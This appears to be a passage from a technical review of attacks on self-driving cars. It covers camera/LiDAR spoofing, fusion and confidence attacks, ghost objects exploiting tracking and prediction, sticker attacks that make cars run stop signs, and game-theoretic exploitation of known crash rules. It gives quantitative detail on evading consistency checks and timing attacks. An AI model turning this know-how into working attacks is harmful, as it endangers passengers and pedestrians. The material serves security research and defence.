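An attacker can also use one object to mislead both sensors, rather than attack each independently. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for a physical shape that neither sensor's software would detect. Changing a solid object's surface alters both its shading in the camera image and where laser pulses hit it. Finding the right shape is harder than designing a sticker because a laser pulse either hits an edge or misses it, so the attacker can't simply calculate how a slightly different shape would change the result. The team developed a method to handle these abrupt changes, 3D-printed the shape, and recorded it with real cameras and LiDARs. They reported that the attack worked from different positions and also worked against other fusion algorithms.

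Hallyburton and others showed in 2022 that falsifying LiDAR data alone can be enough to fool a system that combines LiDAR with a camera. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a box around a car in the image could mean a small car nearby or a large one further off. The possible positions form a frustum, which is a pyramid with its tip cut off. The attack puts false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real object. The camera still detects something in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree. Zhang and colleagues explain that placing the points in this region lets the false LiDAR data dominate the fused result.

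A matching step can miss this. Late fusion often pairs two detections if the overlap of their boxes in the image, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. Say a real car is 40 metres ahead and a false car of the same size is on the same line of sight at a shorter distance *d*. The false car looks larger, and the overlap score is (*d*/40)². With a threshold of 0.5, the false car can be as close as about 28 metres and still match the real one in the image. The software would then place the car about 12 metres nearer than it is, with support from both sensors.

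Of the 59 detection and localization attacks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. Many of the other 55 would probably be less effective on a car with several sensors, since a camera may still detect a pedestrian missing from the LiDAR data, but researchers haven't shown that fusion would stop them. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that those recommending fusion as a defence often gave no evidence that it would work. They also simulated false infrared and LiDAR signals together, producing ghost objects that the fusion software reported with high confidence. The simulation doesn't show whether anyone could keep both signals aligned on a moving car.

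### How many false sensors a car can tolerate

With enough sensors, the software may be able to work out which ones are wrong. Control theory gives an exact condition for this in an idealised system, where the readings have no noise and the state (such as position and speed) changes by a known linear rule:

next state = *A* × state,

reading of sensor *i* = *Cᵢ* × state + *aᵢ*.

The matrix *A* describes the motion, and *Cᵢ* describes what sensor *i* measures. The false signal *aᵢ* is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be anything for a corrupted one. The state is observable from a group of sensors if their uncorrupted readings over time are enough to determine it. The software can recover the true state no matter which *s* sensors are corrupted if and only if the state remains observable after removing any 2*s* sensors.

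The number is 2*s* because the software isn't told which sensors are corrupted. Suppose that after a certain set of 2*s* sensors is removed, the rest cannot distinguish state X from state Y. Divide the removed sensors into two groups of *s*. If the true state is X, the attacker can make the first group report Y. If the true state is Y, the attacker can make the second group report X. The software receives the same readings in both cases, so it cannot determine which state is true. Conversely, if two states each fit all but *s* of the readings, then all but at most 2*s* of the readings fit both states. If the sensors that gave those shared readings are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

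With only two position sensors, the software cannot correct for a false reading from either one. If one sensor places the car in the centre of the lane and the other places it two metres to the right, the software can detect the conflict but cannot determine which reading is wrong. A third position sensor solves the problem, because removing any two still leaves one that measures the position. If one sensor is false, the other two agree, and the software can reject the reading that differs.

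The car that FusionRipper attacks has satellite positioning, LiDAR and inertial sensors, but only the first two measure its position directly. Inertial sensors measure only changes in motion, so without the other two they can't show where the car started. On roads with lane lines, a camera that detects them adds a third measurement of the car's sideways position.

If the software takes the middle one of three position readings, an attacker who controls one sensor can't push the result outside the range between the two honest readings. Noise weakens this guarantee because it makes the honest readings differ, and the attacker can move the result anywhere between them. If they differ by a metre, the attacker can shift the result by up to a metre.

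The theorem is also stated in terms of the number of corrupted sensors, but one cause can corrupt several at once. Three satellite receivers on the same roof all receive the same forged signals, and a shape like the one Cao and colleagues used misleads the camera and LiDAR together. Software can also spread errors from one sensor to another. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on cars that use satellite data to correct LiDAR scans for the car's own motion. In these cars, false satellite signals also distort the LiDAR points. They doubt that the attack is practical, because the attacker would need the victim's LiDAR data to prepare it.

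Shared causes matter for ordinary failures too. If three sensors fail independently, each 1% of the time, at least two fail together 0.03% of the time. A shared cause that misled two of them 0.5% of the time would make such failures about 17 times as common. An attacker would look for that shared cause, so 0.03% is not an estimate of an attack's chance of success.

### Deciding which source to trust

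When the software cannot identify a false source, it can still estimate how likely one is. It can then compare the likely gain from a true reading with the likely loss from a false one, as the planner does with a late stop and a needless one. However, an attacker's effort depends on what he expects the car to do, since he has a strong reason to take over a source that the car always relies on and no reason to take over one that it ignores.

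*iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) uses game theory to model devices that receive measurements from online services, some of which an attacker may have taken over. In one part of the model, an attacker and a defender compete for control of each service, and every attempt to seize it uses up resources. In another, a device receives the services' messages and decides which ones to trust. A third part uses control theory to calculate how much a false message would harm the device. The parts depend on one another, because a message that can do more harm is worth more to the attacker, who will then try harder to control the service.

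The paper proves that such strategic trust keeps the probability of compromise below a worst-case limit, no matter how much attack and defence cost. This is because devices stop trusting a service if an attacker controls it too often, and controlling it is then no longer worth his money. In a simulation with two autonomous vehicles, strategic trust did better than simple fixed policies.

The model concerns hacked data services, so it applies only by analogy to a laser aimed at a LiDAR. It also needs values for what the attacker gains and spends. A company might estimate these for a rival or a thief, but could hardly do so for a prankster. Finally, a car cannot stop trusting its main sensors as it could a data service, because without them it would have to stop driving.

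### Attacks on stated confidence

Both the Kalman filter and the trust calculation depend on how certain each source claims to be. When that figure comes from a neural network, an attacker can try to change it while leaving the network's answer alone. The search for an adversarial example then has a different target. If *f* is the network's answer and *u* its stated confidence, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input *x* that minimises

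λ‖δ‖ + *J*(*u*(*x* + δ), target confidence), while keeping *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*).

Here λ and *J* have the same meaning as in the search for a misleading sticker. A test that counts only correct answers would miss such an attack. Estimating confidence by comparing several networks makes the search harder, but an attacker with access to all of them can look for an input on which they agree when they should not, or disagree about something obvious.

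In the localization example, an attacker can shift the estimated position much further in a single step by making the accurate LiDAR readings look less precise than by making the false satellite readings look more precise. If he gives the false readings the same reported standard deviation as LiDAR, 0.1 metres, their weight rises from 4% to 50%. But the consistency check also becomes stricter, so the largest undetected shift in one step is 21 centimetres. Reducing their reported standard deviation further cannot raise this limit above 30 centimetres, three times LiDAR's standard deviation. If he instead raises LiDAR's reported standard deviation to 1 metre, the limit is 2.7 metres.

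An attacker could flood the LiDAR with light so that its readings match the map poorly. The software would then correctly report high uncertainty and rely more on the satellites, so the attacker may not need to falsify the LiDAR's confidence. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker waits for a period of high uncertainty. Jamming the LiDAR might create one, but the FusionRipper trials did not include jamming. Engineers could limit the weight given to satellite readings even when every other source is uncertain, and let the inertial sensors guide the car for the few seconds it needs to stop. However, this limit would sometimes also stop the car in heavy rain or on newly altered streets, when genuine satellite readings could have kept it in its lane.

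## From a sensing error or a blind spot to a driving decision

An attack can hide a stop sign from a car's camera in most frames and still leave the car's driving unchanged. The car will run the sign only if the sign stays off the software's list of objects until it is too late to brake. Tracking, prediction and planning come between a false reading and the brakes, and each can cancel an error or make it larger. The planner also has to allow for areas the sensors can't see, such as the space behind a parked van.

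### Tracing an error through the software

Zhang and colleagues used the 121 papers in their survey to build what they call the System Error Propagation Graph. Each graph traces a physical attack, such as false laser pulses, through the software errors it causes to a physical consequence, such as hard braking or a collision. The arrow between each step and the next is labelled with a condition for the error to pass on, for example that sensor fusion gives LiDAR more weight than the camera.

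Every step also has attributes. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. Continuity is how consistently the error persists from frame to frame, and an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets a medium grade at best. Distance is how far from the car the effect appears, and only a nearby error can cause hard braking or a collision. Other attributes are the size of the error and whether it changes over time.

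The grades are coarse, so a graph can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often. Two experts drew each graph by hand and resolved disagreements by discussion. The team then asked 15 security researchers to check a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% of them rated it correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of its treatment of uncertainty. Researchers checking their own attacks can confirm that a graph describes the attacks accurately, but they may be generous in judging whether the attacks would work. The graphs also leave out end-to-end networks, which have no separate tracker or predictor through which to trace an error.

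### A ghost car close ahead and one farther away

The survey's main example is a ghost car made with false laser pulses. The direct way to make a self-driving car brake hard is to place the ghost just in front of it, but Zhang and colleagues think this is often impractical because a convincing ghost at that distance needs so many points.

A ghost farther away needs fewer points, but it has to persist and move. The tracker then follows it like any other vehicle, and the prediction system projects its movement over the next few seconds. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the planner may brake hard to avoid the predicted conflict, even if the ghost is never close to the car.

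Tracking can make up for an unsteady attack by turning a flickering ghost into a steady object for the planner. Suppose a tracker accepts an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it after six consecutive misses. If a ghost appears in 70% of frames at random, there is a 24% chance that any given four consecutive frames all contain it, so the tracker will soon accept it. After that, the chance that it is missing from any given six consecutive frames is only 0.07%, so the tracker will rarely drop it.

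Prediction enlarges small movements. If the ghost shifts 10 centimetres towards the car's lane in each frame, at ten frames a second, it appears to move at 1 metre per second. Prediction then places it three metres further over in three seconds' time, almost the width of a lane. The attacker needs some precision, because jitter can hide this movement. The ghosts that Sato's team made in 2023 jittered by about 35 centimetres between frames, which over two frames could look like a speed of 3.5 metres per second in any direction. If the errors are independent, fitting a line through a full second of positions cuts the typical error in speed to about 0.3 metres per second, so the tracker passes on a clearer false movement when the ghost lasts longer.

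Zhang and colleagues think existing equipment can produce a ghost with enough continuity, but they inferred this route from the graph and did not demonstrate it on a moving car. The route also depends on the car giving more weight to LiDAR than to a camera that shows an empty road.

### Attacks on tracking and prediction

Other researchers have attacked tracking directly. In 2020, Jia and others shifted the detected position of an object for only a few frames, which sent its track along a false path. Müller and others later achieved a similar effect by projecting patterns into the scene. According to Zhang and colleagues, most such studies assume that the car detects objects by camera alone.

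Prediction attacks can use a real vehicle, whose driver follows a path calculated to make the self-driving car's software predict a manoeuvre the driver won't make, such as a lane change. A 2022 study found it much harder to keep the prediction wrong for six frames than for one. Lou and others gave the first physical demonstration of a prediction attack in 2024 by placing objects around a parked car. The objects distorted the LiDAR detections, so the software predicted that the parked car would move and braked hard to give way.

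These results may not carry over to a complete driving system. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. A parked car would probably not trigger the error in Apollo. Apollo also uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise bases its predictions mainly on the lane.

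The survey team tried three further ideas on recorded drives. First, they switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and after half a second discarded the old one, along with the record of the car's past movement. The new track was too short for the software to predict where a vehicle still in plain view would go. Uber's software made much the same mistake in Tempe without any attacker. In the second trial, an error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. In the third, the team delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the software missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The team edited the data to produce these errors and showed selected cases, so the trials provide no success rates.

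### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often hiding a stop sign from a car's detector leads to a traffic violation. They printed stop signs with published sticker attacks and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away. They then used the detection rates in a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and working controls. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 40, 48 and 56 km/h, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames on average, but the car never ran the stop sign.

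The 71.2% figure for the method from Eykholt's group is a misleading average over nine distance ranges. Beyond 20 metres, the detector could not find even an unaltered sign, so the attack scored nearly 100% there. In the four ranges where the detector worked, the average was only 35%, and in two of those the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The attack has to work before the last point at which the car can still stop. Ignoring any delay, the braking distance is

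*v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 6 m/s² this gives 15 metres from 48 km/h and 20 metres from 56 km/h. One attack still let the detector find the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so at 48 km/h the tracker had the sign on its list in time.

The team then redesigned the attacks to focus on the stretch between where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can brake for it. They also tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. The table gives the stop-sign results for one detector and the pedestrian results averaged over three detectors.

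| Speed | Ran stop sign, original attack | Ran stop sign, redesigned attack | Hit pedestrian, original attack | Hit pedestrian, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0% | 10% | 7% | 57% |
| 48 km/h | 0% | 80% | 53% | 93% |
| 56 km/h | 0% | 100% | 80% | 97% |

For this detector, the share of frames with a hidden stop sign rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 56 km/h went from none to ten out of ten because the extra frames were hidden where they affected whether the car stopped. The single violation at 40 km/h required a further adjustment. The paper's claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole car holds for the stop signs but not for the T-shirt, whose original version already caused collisions in 47% of runs.

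Gentle braking made the car easier to mislead. With deceleration limited to 3.4 m/s², the car needed about 36 metres to stop from 56 km/h, so it had to react while the stop sign was still small in the image and easier to hide. Even the original attack made the car run the sign in 20% to 50% of trials, depending on the tracker.

The simulation probably made hiding the sign look harder than it is in one respect. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of filmed frames, the simulator removed it from 60% of frames at random, so the chance of missing it in any given six frames in a row was only 5%. On a road, misses tend to cluster, so a tracker may lose the sign more often. Ten runs per speed are also too few to rule out an occasional violation.

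### Scoring a whole drive

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this gap between missed frames and violations as a reason to test attacks on physical vehicles. Researchers mostly test end-to-end cars by letting the software drive in a simulator and scoring the result. In this closed-loop testing, each action changes what the car senses next.

*AD²* (2026) applies three existing attacks to end-to-end systems and uses a standard driving score,

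score = percentage of route completed × penalty factor.

The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that stalls halfway without hitting anything scores 50, the same as one that completes its route but hits a pedestrian. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes these cases by reporting stalls, collisions and departures from the road separately.

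Even an unattacked car strays somewhat from its reference path in a simulator. *ReasonBreak* (2026) therefore subtracts the deviation of an unattacked run from that of the attacked run and counts an attack as successful only if the excess stays above a threshold for several steps. Small errors can grow in a closed loop. A heading error of one degree at 50 km/h moves the car sideways by 24 centimetres a second until something corrects it.

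*Challenger* (2025) tests end-to-end systems on generated video in which other cars cut in or overtake aggressively. The paths that four systems planned for the next three seconds led to collisions substantially more often than on ordinary recordings. These were only plans, and a moving car might have corrected some of them a moment later.

### A person who may be behind the van

A car can also make a bad decision when its sensors and perception work perfectly. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden behind other vehicles. In San Francisco, a bus hid a car in one collision, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a car that was turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports to the regulator assigned no blame.

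A simple calculation shows how fast a car can safely pass a parked van. Say that someone steps out past the van's outer edge when the front of the car is a distance *d* away. The car can stop in time if

*d* ≥ *vr* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *r* is the delay before the brakes act. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 18 metres. If he appears when the car is very close, its front will have gone by before he reaches its path. Let *c* be the gap between the van and the car's path, and *u* his speed. The car passes first if

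*d* ≤ *vc* / *u*.

With a gap of one metre and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, this holds up to 9.3 metres. If he steps out when the car is between 9.3 and 18 metres away, it can neither stop nor get past in time. To remove that danger zone, the car has to drive no faster than

*v* = 2*a*(*c*/*u* − *r*).

The limit is 18 km/h for someone walking, and less than 2 km/h for someone running at 3 metres per second. If the car passes one metre further from the van, these limits rise to 52 and 18 km/h. The formula ignores the chance that the person stops or gets clear, but it shows how strongly the limit depends on the speed the planner assumes for someone who may not exist. On a street lined with parked vans, a car whose planner always allowed for a runner one metre away would barely move.

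The planner can use earlier observations to narrow down where a hidden road user could be. If the space behind the van was clearly visible and empty two seconds ago, a runner could have moved at most six metres into it since then. This is a form of reachability analysis, which calculates every position that a hidden road user could have reached. Nyberg and colleagues' method updates this set of positions as the view changes and guarantees that the planned path avoids it. The guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, so it would not apply to a child who runs into the road.

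### Stopping for harmless objects

Caution can also make a car stop needlessly when everything is in view. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched the planners of Apollo and Autoware for such stops. They gave the planners correct information about every object, so any mistake came from the decision rules. Their tool, PlanFuzz, generates scenes with an added object that should not affect the car's driving, such as a box entirely off the road. It then adjusts the scene to bring the planner closer to changing its decision, and reports a flaw if the car stops or gives up a manoeuvre.

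The tool found nine flaws. One was probably a programming error, but the other eight came from over-cautious margins or logic. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently.

One flaw in Apollo was that its planner used a fixed safety margin of 0.4 metres on each side. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, objects just outside both edges leave 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres of usable width. Apollo's standard car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. Autoware had a similar flaw. In a simulation with the complete system, it stopped on a clear road because of two cardboard boxes beside the road and was still stopped half an hour later. The team also drove a real car by hand between a box and a rubbish bin in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recording. Autoware detected both objects correctly, but its decision in every frame was to stop.

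At a junction with stop signs on all sides, Apollo could mistake bicycles parked off the road for traffic that had arrived first, and wait for them to leave. Another flaw let a vehicle close behind the car prevent it from changing lanes. The boxes and bicycles would look harmless to passers-by. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use ghost objects beside the road in place of real boxes, though nobody has tested this on a car.

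The evidence comes from open-source planners with hand-written rules, and PlanFuzz needs their source code. Wan and colleagues also cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. They suspected the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but there was no official explanation. A learned planner may not have the same flaws, but if it does, they will be harder to find.

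A smaller safety margin could prevent needless stops for boxes, but it might also endanger a person standing in the same place. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down. In the narrow lane, the car has about 29 centimetres to spare on each side. A fixed margin of 40 centimetres stops it at any speed, but one that fell to 25 centimetres at walking pace would let it creep through. The boxes could still slow the car but would no longer block it. The team left designing such margins to later work because they would also have to suit the vehicle and the road.

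### Keeping a stop available

Contingency planning is another way to handle the same dilemma. The planner prepares for several possible futures and chooses a next step that suits the likely one while leaving a safe response to the others. In Nyberg and colleagues' method, the likely future is that visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from a blind spot. The planner also calculates where hidden road users could be and keeps a way to avoid them.

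This lets the car plan for information it will soon have. Suppose the car is approaching the van at 50 km/h and will see everyone who could reach its path once it is 22 metres away. It needs only 18 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed until then. If it can't see them all until it is 12 metres away, it has to slow to about 40 km/h by that point. At a gentle 2 m/s², it would need to start slowing about 30 metres from the van. If the space turns out to be empty, the car can speed up again.

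A separate safety check could also prevent the collision by overriding an ordinary planner. But a planner that doesn't account for the check may drive on until the check has to brake hard. Planning for the hidden road user from the start allows a smoother response. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, in simulated junctions with blocked views, such a planner completed its task in up to 30.17% less time than the methods it was compared with. That planner assumes hidden vehicles keep to their lanes, and the paper acknowledges that risk is harder to estimate reliably for pedestrians.

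Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, so the planner treats visible space with no detected object as empty and can use it to rule out hidden people. If someone floods the LiDAR with light and the software misses a pedestrian in plain view, the planner may speed up towards him. The software could instead treat any direction with disrupted readings as hidden and slow down, as it does for the van. The attacker could then no longer use the light to make the car speed up, but he could still use it to slow the car down.

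## When the car's crash rule is known in advance

Someone who knows how a self-driving car responds to danger can sometimes use that response against its passengers, without sending a false signal or putting up a misleading object. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin gave an early warning that if people generally know how a car avoids crashes, other drivers may be tempted to "game" it, for example by cutting in front because they know it will slow down or swerve.

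In *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, Osório and Pinto (2019) turned the warning into a mathematical model. In their example, an elderly man is riding in a self-driving car when a young man steps in front of it, too late for the car to stop. The car can hit him, or it can leave the road and put its passenger at risk. If the software minimizes overall harm and counts harm to the young man as worse, the car will leave the road. A young man who knows this can step out on purpose and endanger the passenger at no risk to himself. Osório and Pinto call this the malicious pedestrian problem. The pedestrian represents anyone who exploits a known rule, including criminals and terrorists, and the harm may be financial or legal instead of physical.

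### The malicious pedestrian model

In the model, the car can take one of two actions. Action I protects the people inside. With probability *p* it avoids a collision and nobody is harmed; otherwise the car injures the pedestrian. Action O protects the people outside. With probability *q* nobody is harmed; otherwise the passengers are harmed.

The model puts all gains and losses on one scale, with zero for an encounter in which nobody comes to harm. Let *d* be the harm to the passengers, *h* the harm to an innocent pedestrian and *b* the harm to a malicious one. The malicious pedestrian gains *g* if the passengers come to harm. Passengers and innocent pedestrians also mind harm to each other, by a fraction α between 0 (not at all) and 1 (as much as harm to themselves). The expected payoffs are then:

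| | Action I (protect passengers) | Action O (protect pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | −(1 − *p*)α*h* | −(1 − *q*)*d* |
| Innocent pedestrian | −(1 − *p*)*h* | −(1 − *q*)α*d* |
| Malicious pedestrian | −(1 − *p*)*b* | +(1 − *q*)*g* |

The car is supposed to maximise the combined welfare of the passengers and the pedestrian. Osório and Pinto leave the malicious pedestrian out of this sum, because otherwise the car's choice would depend on how much he enjoys hurting people. But the car can't tell which kind of pedestrian it has met, so it treats everyone as innocent. Adding the first two rows gives −(1 + α)(1 − *p*)*h* for Action I and −(1 + α)(1 − *q*)*d* for Action O. The factor 1 + α cancels, and the car should protect its passengers if

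(1 − *q*)*d* ≥ (1 − *p*)*h*.

Otherwise it should protect the pedestrian. A malicious pedestrian can therefore look for a situation in which the rule favours him. His expected payoff there is (1 − *q*)*g*, which is positive, and in the model he runs no risk of injury.

Osório and Pinto's first proposition is that the car is open to manipulation if the attacker knows its rule and his estimates of the probabilities and harms match the car's. The proposition establishes only that he has an incentive, and an attack also requires someone who wants to harm the passengers.

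Now suppose he believes that the car will protect its passengers with probability μ. He has no reason to step out if his expected loss is at least as large as his expected gain:

μ(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ (1 − μ)(1 − *q*)*g*.

Solving for μ gives the condition for deterrence, which is their second proposition:

μ ≥ (1 − *q*)*g* / [(1 − *q*)*g* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

The required probability rises with his gain and falls with the harm he would suffer. He can be unsure what the car will do because its choice is partly random, which Osório and Pinto call internal uncertainty, or because the choice is fixed but unknown to him, which they call external uncertainty.

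### Random choice by the car

To model internal uncertainty, Osório and Pinto have the software calculate

*m* = (1 − *q*)*d* − (1 − *p*)*h*

and add a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The car protects its passengers if the total is zero or more. This happens with probability μ = Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

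In Osório and Pinto's worked example, all harms and the attacker's gain equal 1. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.75, protecting the passengers carries a 50% risk of harm and protecting the pedestrian carries 25%, so a car without noise always protects the pedestrian. To deter the attacker, a car has to protect its passengers at least a third of the time, since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. They then swap the values of *p* and *q*. A car without noise now always protects its passengers, and the attacker is deterred as long as the car protects them at least two thirds of the time. The table also shows the attacker's expected payoff, calculated from their formulas.

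| Noise σ | Car protects passengers (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.75) | Attacker's payoff | Car protects passengers (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.5) | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | 100% | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 31% | +0.02 | 69% | −0.02 |
| 1 | 40% | −0.05 | 60% | +0.05 |

In the first situation, noise of 1 deters him but noise of 0.5 does not. In the second, noise of 1 creates a new incentive. The paper's third proposition generalises this: when the rule favours the pedestrian, deterrence requires enough noise, and when it favours the passengers, noise only makes the car's decisions worse.

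The paper does not give the exact turning point, but it follows from the formulas. A standard bell curve has a third of its area below −0.431, so σ must be at least 0.25 / 0.431, or about 0.58, to deter the attacker. With *p* and *q* exchanged, σ must be at most that value. A car that used the same noise in both situations could therefore deter the attacker in only one of them, unless σ was exactly that value.

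Osório and Pinto say that uncertainty generally cannot be selective, which is true when it comes from poor measurements. But software that adds noise on purpose has already calculated *m*, so it could randomise only when *m* favours the pedestrian.

Symmetric noise also has a limit that the paper does not mention. If *m* is negative, the car will protect its passengers less than half the time, however large σ is. In the first situation, deterring an attacker with a gain of 2 requires the car to protect its passengers exactly half the time, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, so no amount of noise can deter him or anyone with a larger gain. Software could instead use a weighted coin, but for a gain of 10 the coin would have to favour the passengers 83% of the time, and the car would then take the more harmful action in most encounters with innocent people.

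### What randomness costs innocent pedestrians

Even at the threshold of 0.58, the car takes the worse action in a third of the innocent encounters of the first kind. Each such choice raises the expected harm from 0.25 to 0.5, so the average increase is 0.25 / 3, or about 0.083 per innocent encounter. Deterring one attack spares the passengers an expected harm of 0.25. With no concern for others in the payoffs (α = 0), noise is therefore worthwhile only if there would be at least one malicious encounter for every three innocent ones without it.

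This calculation, which also goes beyond the paper, overstates the case for randomness because it assumes that the noise deters every attacker and does no damage where the rule already favours the passengers. If people mind harm to others as much as harm to themselves (α = 1), the loss from noise doubles, and noise is worthwhile only if there are at least two malicious encounters for every three innocent ones. It is hard to imagine a city where so many of the people who step in front of cars mean to hurt the passengers.

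Lin considered random choice for a different reason. If a car had to hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, choosing at random would avoid discriminating by age. But Lin found it troubling to leave lives to chance when there might be reasons for a choice. He also argued that a programmer has less excuse than a driver, because the programmer decides long before the crash rather than in a split second. A company that randomised would have decided in advance to accept some avoidable injuries to innocent people.

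Regulators would probably also object to such a design. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. A competent driver who saw the safer option would not choose the other one a third of the time. Osório and Pinto expect little support for internal uncertainty where lives are at stake, and think it may suit other automated systems better.

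### Keeping the rule secret

With external uncertainty, the car always takes the less harmful action, so the attacker's doubt does not put innocent pedestrians at greater risk. Here μ is only the attacker's belief about what the car will do. In the first situation, he stays on the kerb if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the car will protect its passengers.

Even if the crash rule is secret, people can learn about it from the car's past decisions. Suppose the attacker initially considers every rate at which the car might protect its passengers, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. If he then hears of *n* comparable incidents in which it protected the pedestrian every time, he can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that it will protect its passengers next time as 1 / (*n* + 2). This is 50% before any incident, 33% after one and 25% after two, so he is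 no longer deterred after the second incident. The incidents can involve different cars, because a whole fleet usually runs the same software.

Learning the rule could be slower in practice, because crashes that force such a choice are rare, no two are quite alike, and an update may change the car's response in the meantime. But accident reports can reveal a rule without statistics. The published inquiry into the Tempe crash disclosed Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking, and the one into the San Francisco crash disclosed Cruise's instruction to pull over after a side impact.

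Relying on secrecy also conflicts with the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 work on military ciphers, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. A cipher can meet this standard because its users keep only a key secret, and they can replace the key if it leaks. A company can't so easily replace its decision about whom its cars protect. Random choice fits the principle because the company could publish the exact odds and the attacker still couldn't predict the next decision. The company would also have a reason to publish the odds, since they deter only people who know about them.

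Security experts disagree about how far the principle extends, as Osório and Pinto explain. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) would apply it to the finished software as well as the design, whereas Almeshekah and others (2013) argue that obscurity and deception can deter and slow attackers. Swire (2004) attributes the disagreement to differences in how easily attacks can be repeated. A hacker can probe software repeatedly with little effort, but each physical attack takes much more, and the target may change before the next. The malicious pedestrian falls between these cases. He can approach the kerb repeatedly to learn when cars brake, but to learn what a car does when it can no longer stop in time, he has to stand in front of it or wait for an accident involving someone else.

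There are good reasons for openness apart from security. Lin argues that it is hard to defend a car that may sacrifice its passenger without his knowledge or consent, and Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI* quotes his advice to make the ethics programming transparent. The article also reports his suggestion that a cyclist's safety might come before that of the people in the car, since whoever introduces a risk should bear most of it. Publishing such a rule would give the malicious pedestrian the information he needs. Lin both warns of this danger and recommends transparency, but his 2016 chapter does not work out how to reconcile the two.

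Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers have to explain their control strategies to the approval authority, but they may keep their detailed hazard analysis confidential as long as inspectors can see it. The regulation also includes a public table of example responses. If a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk, the car should yield, slow down and stop. It should respond in much the same way when a vehicle cuts in, and Lin thought drivers would exploit this behaviour.

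An end-to-end system may have no written crash rule to publish or hide. Japan listed the limited visibility of such a system's decision-making as one of its concerns in an October 2026 proposal, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. An attacker could still try to learn how the cars behave by watching them.

### Whether cars rank lives

Osório and Pinto's car compares the harm to one person with the harm to another. There is little public evidence that real cars do this. The Ethics Alarms blog post *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017) reports that Sebastian Thrun, founder of the research division Google X, said in 2014 that a Google car that could not avoid a collision would hit the smaller object. Lin replied that the smaller object could be a baby stroller. A Google patent from the same year followed similar logic, though the post does not establish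 whether Google ever used it. Thrun's remark was about the size of objects rather than harm to people, and it is too old to show how Waymo's software works now.

Experts also disagree about whether the question arises at all. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that no ethical problem of self-driving cars has the form of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone must choose which people a runaway trolley will kill. It compares driving to a model in which software acts step by step without fully knowing the world around it. In contrast, All About Industries' *Safety and reliability must be ensured* quotes Thomas Wagner, a traffic psychologist at the German testing company Dekra, who says developers have to decide who might come to harm in an unavoidable accident. He describes this as programming routines to distribute the risk among the people involved.

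The accident record fits the Brookings argument better. Uber's software did not weigh Elaine Herzberg's life against anyone else's, because it never identified her as a pedestrian, and Cruise's software did not detect that a woman was under the car. But both systems followed fixed rules in an emergency, and an attacker can exploit a fixed rule even if it does not weigh lives.

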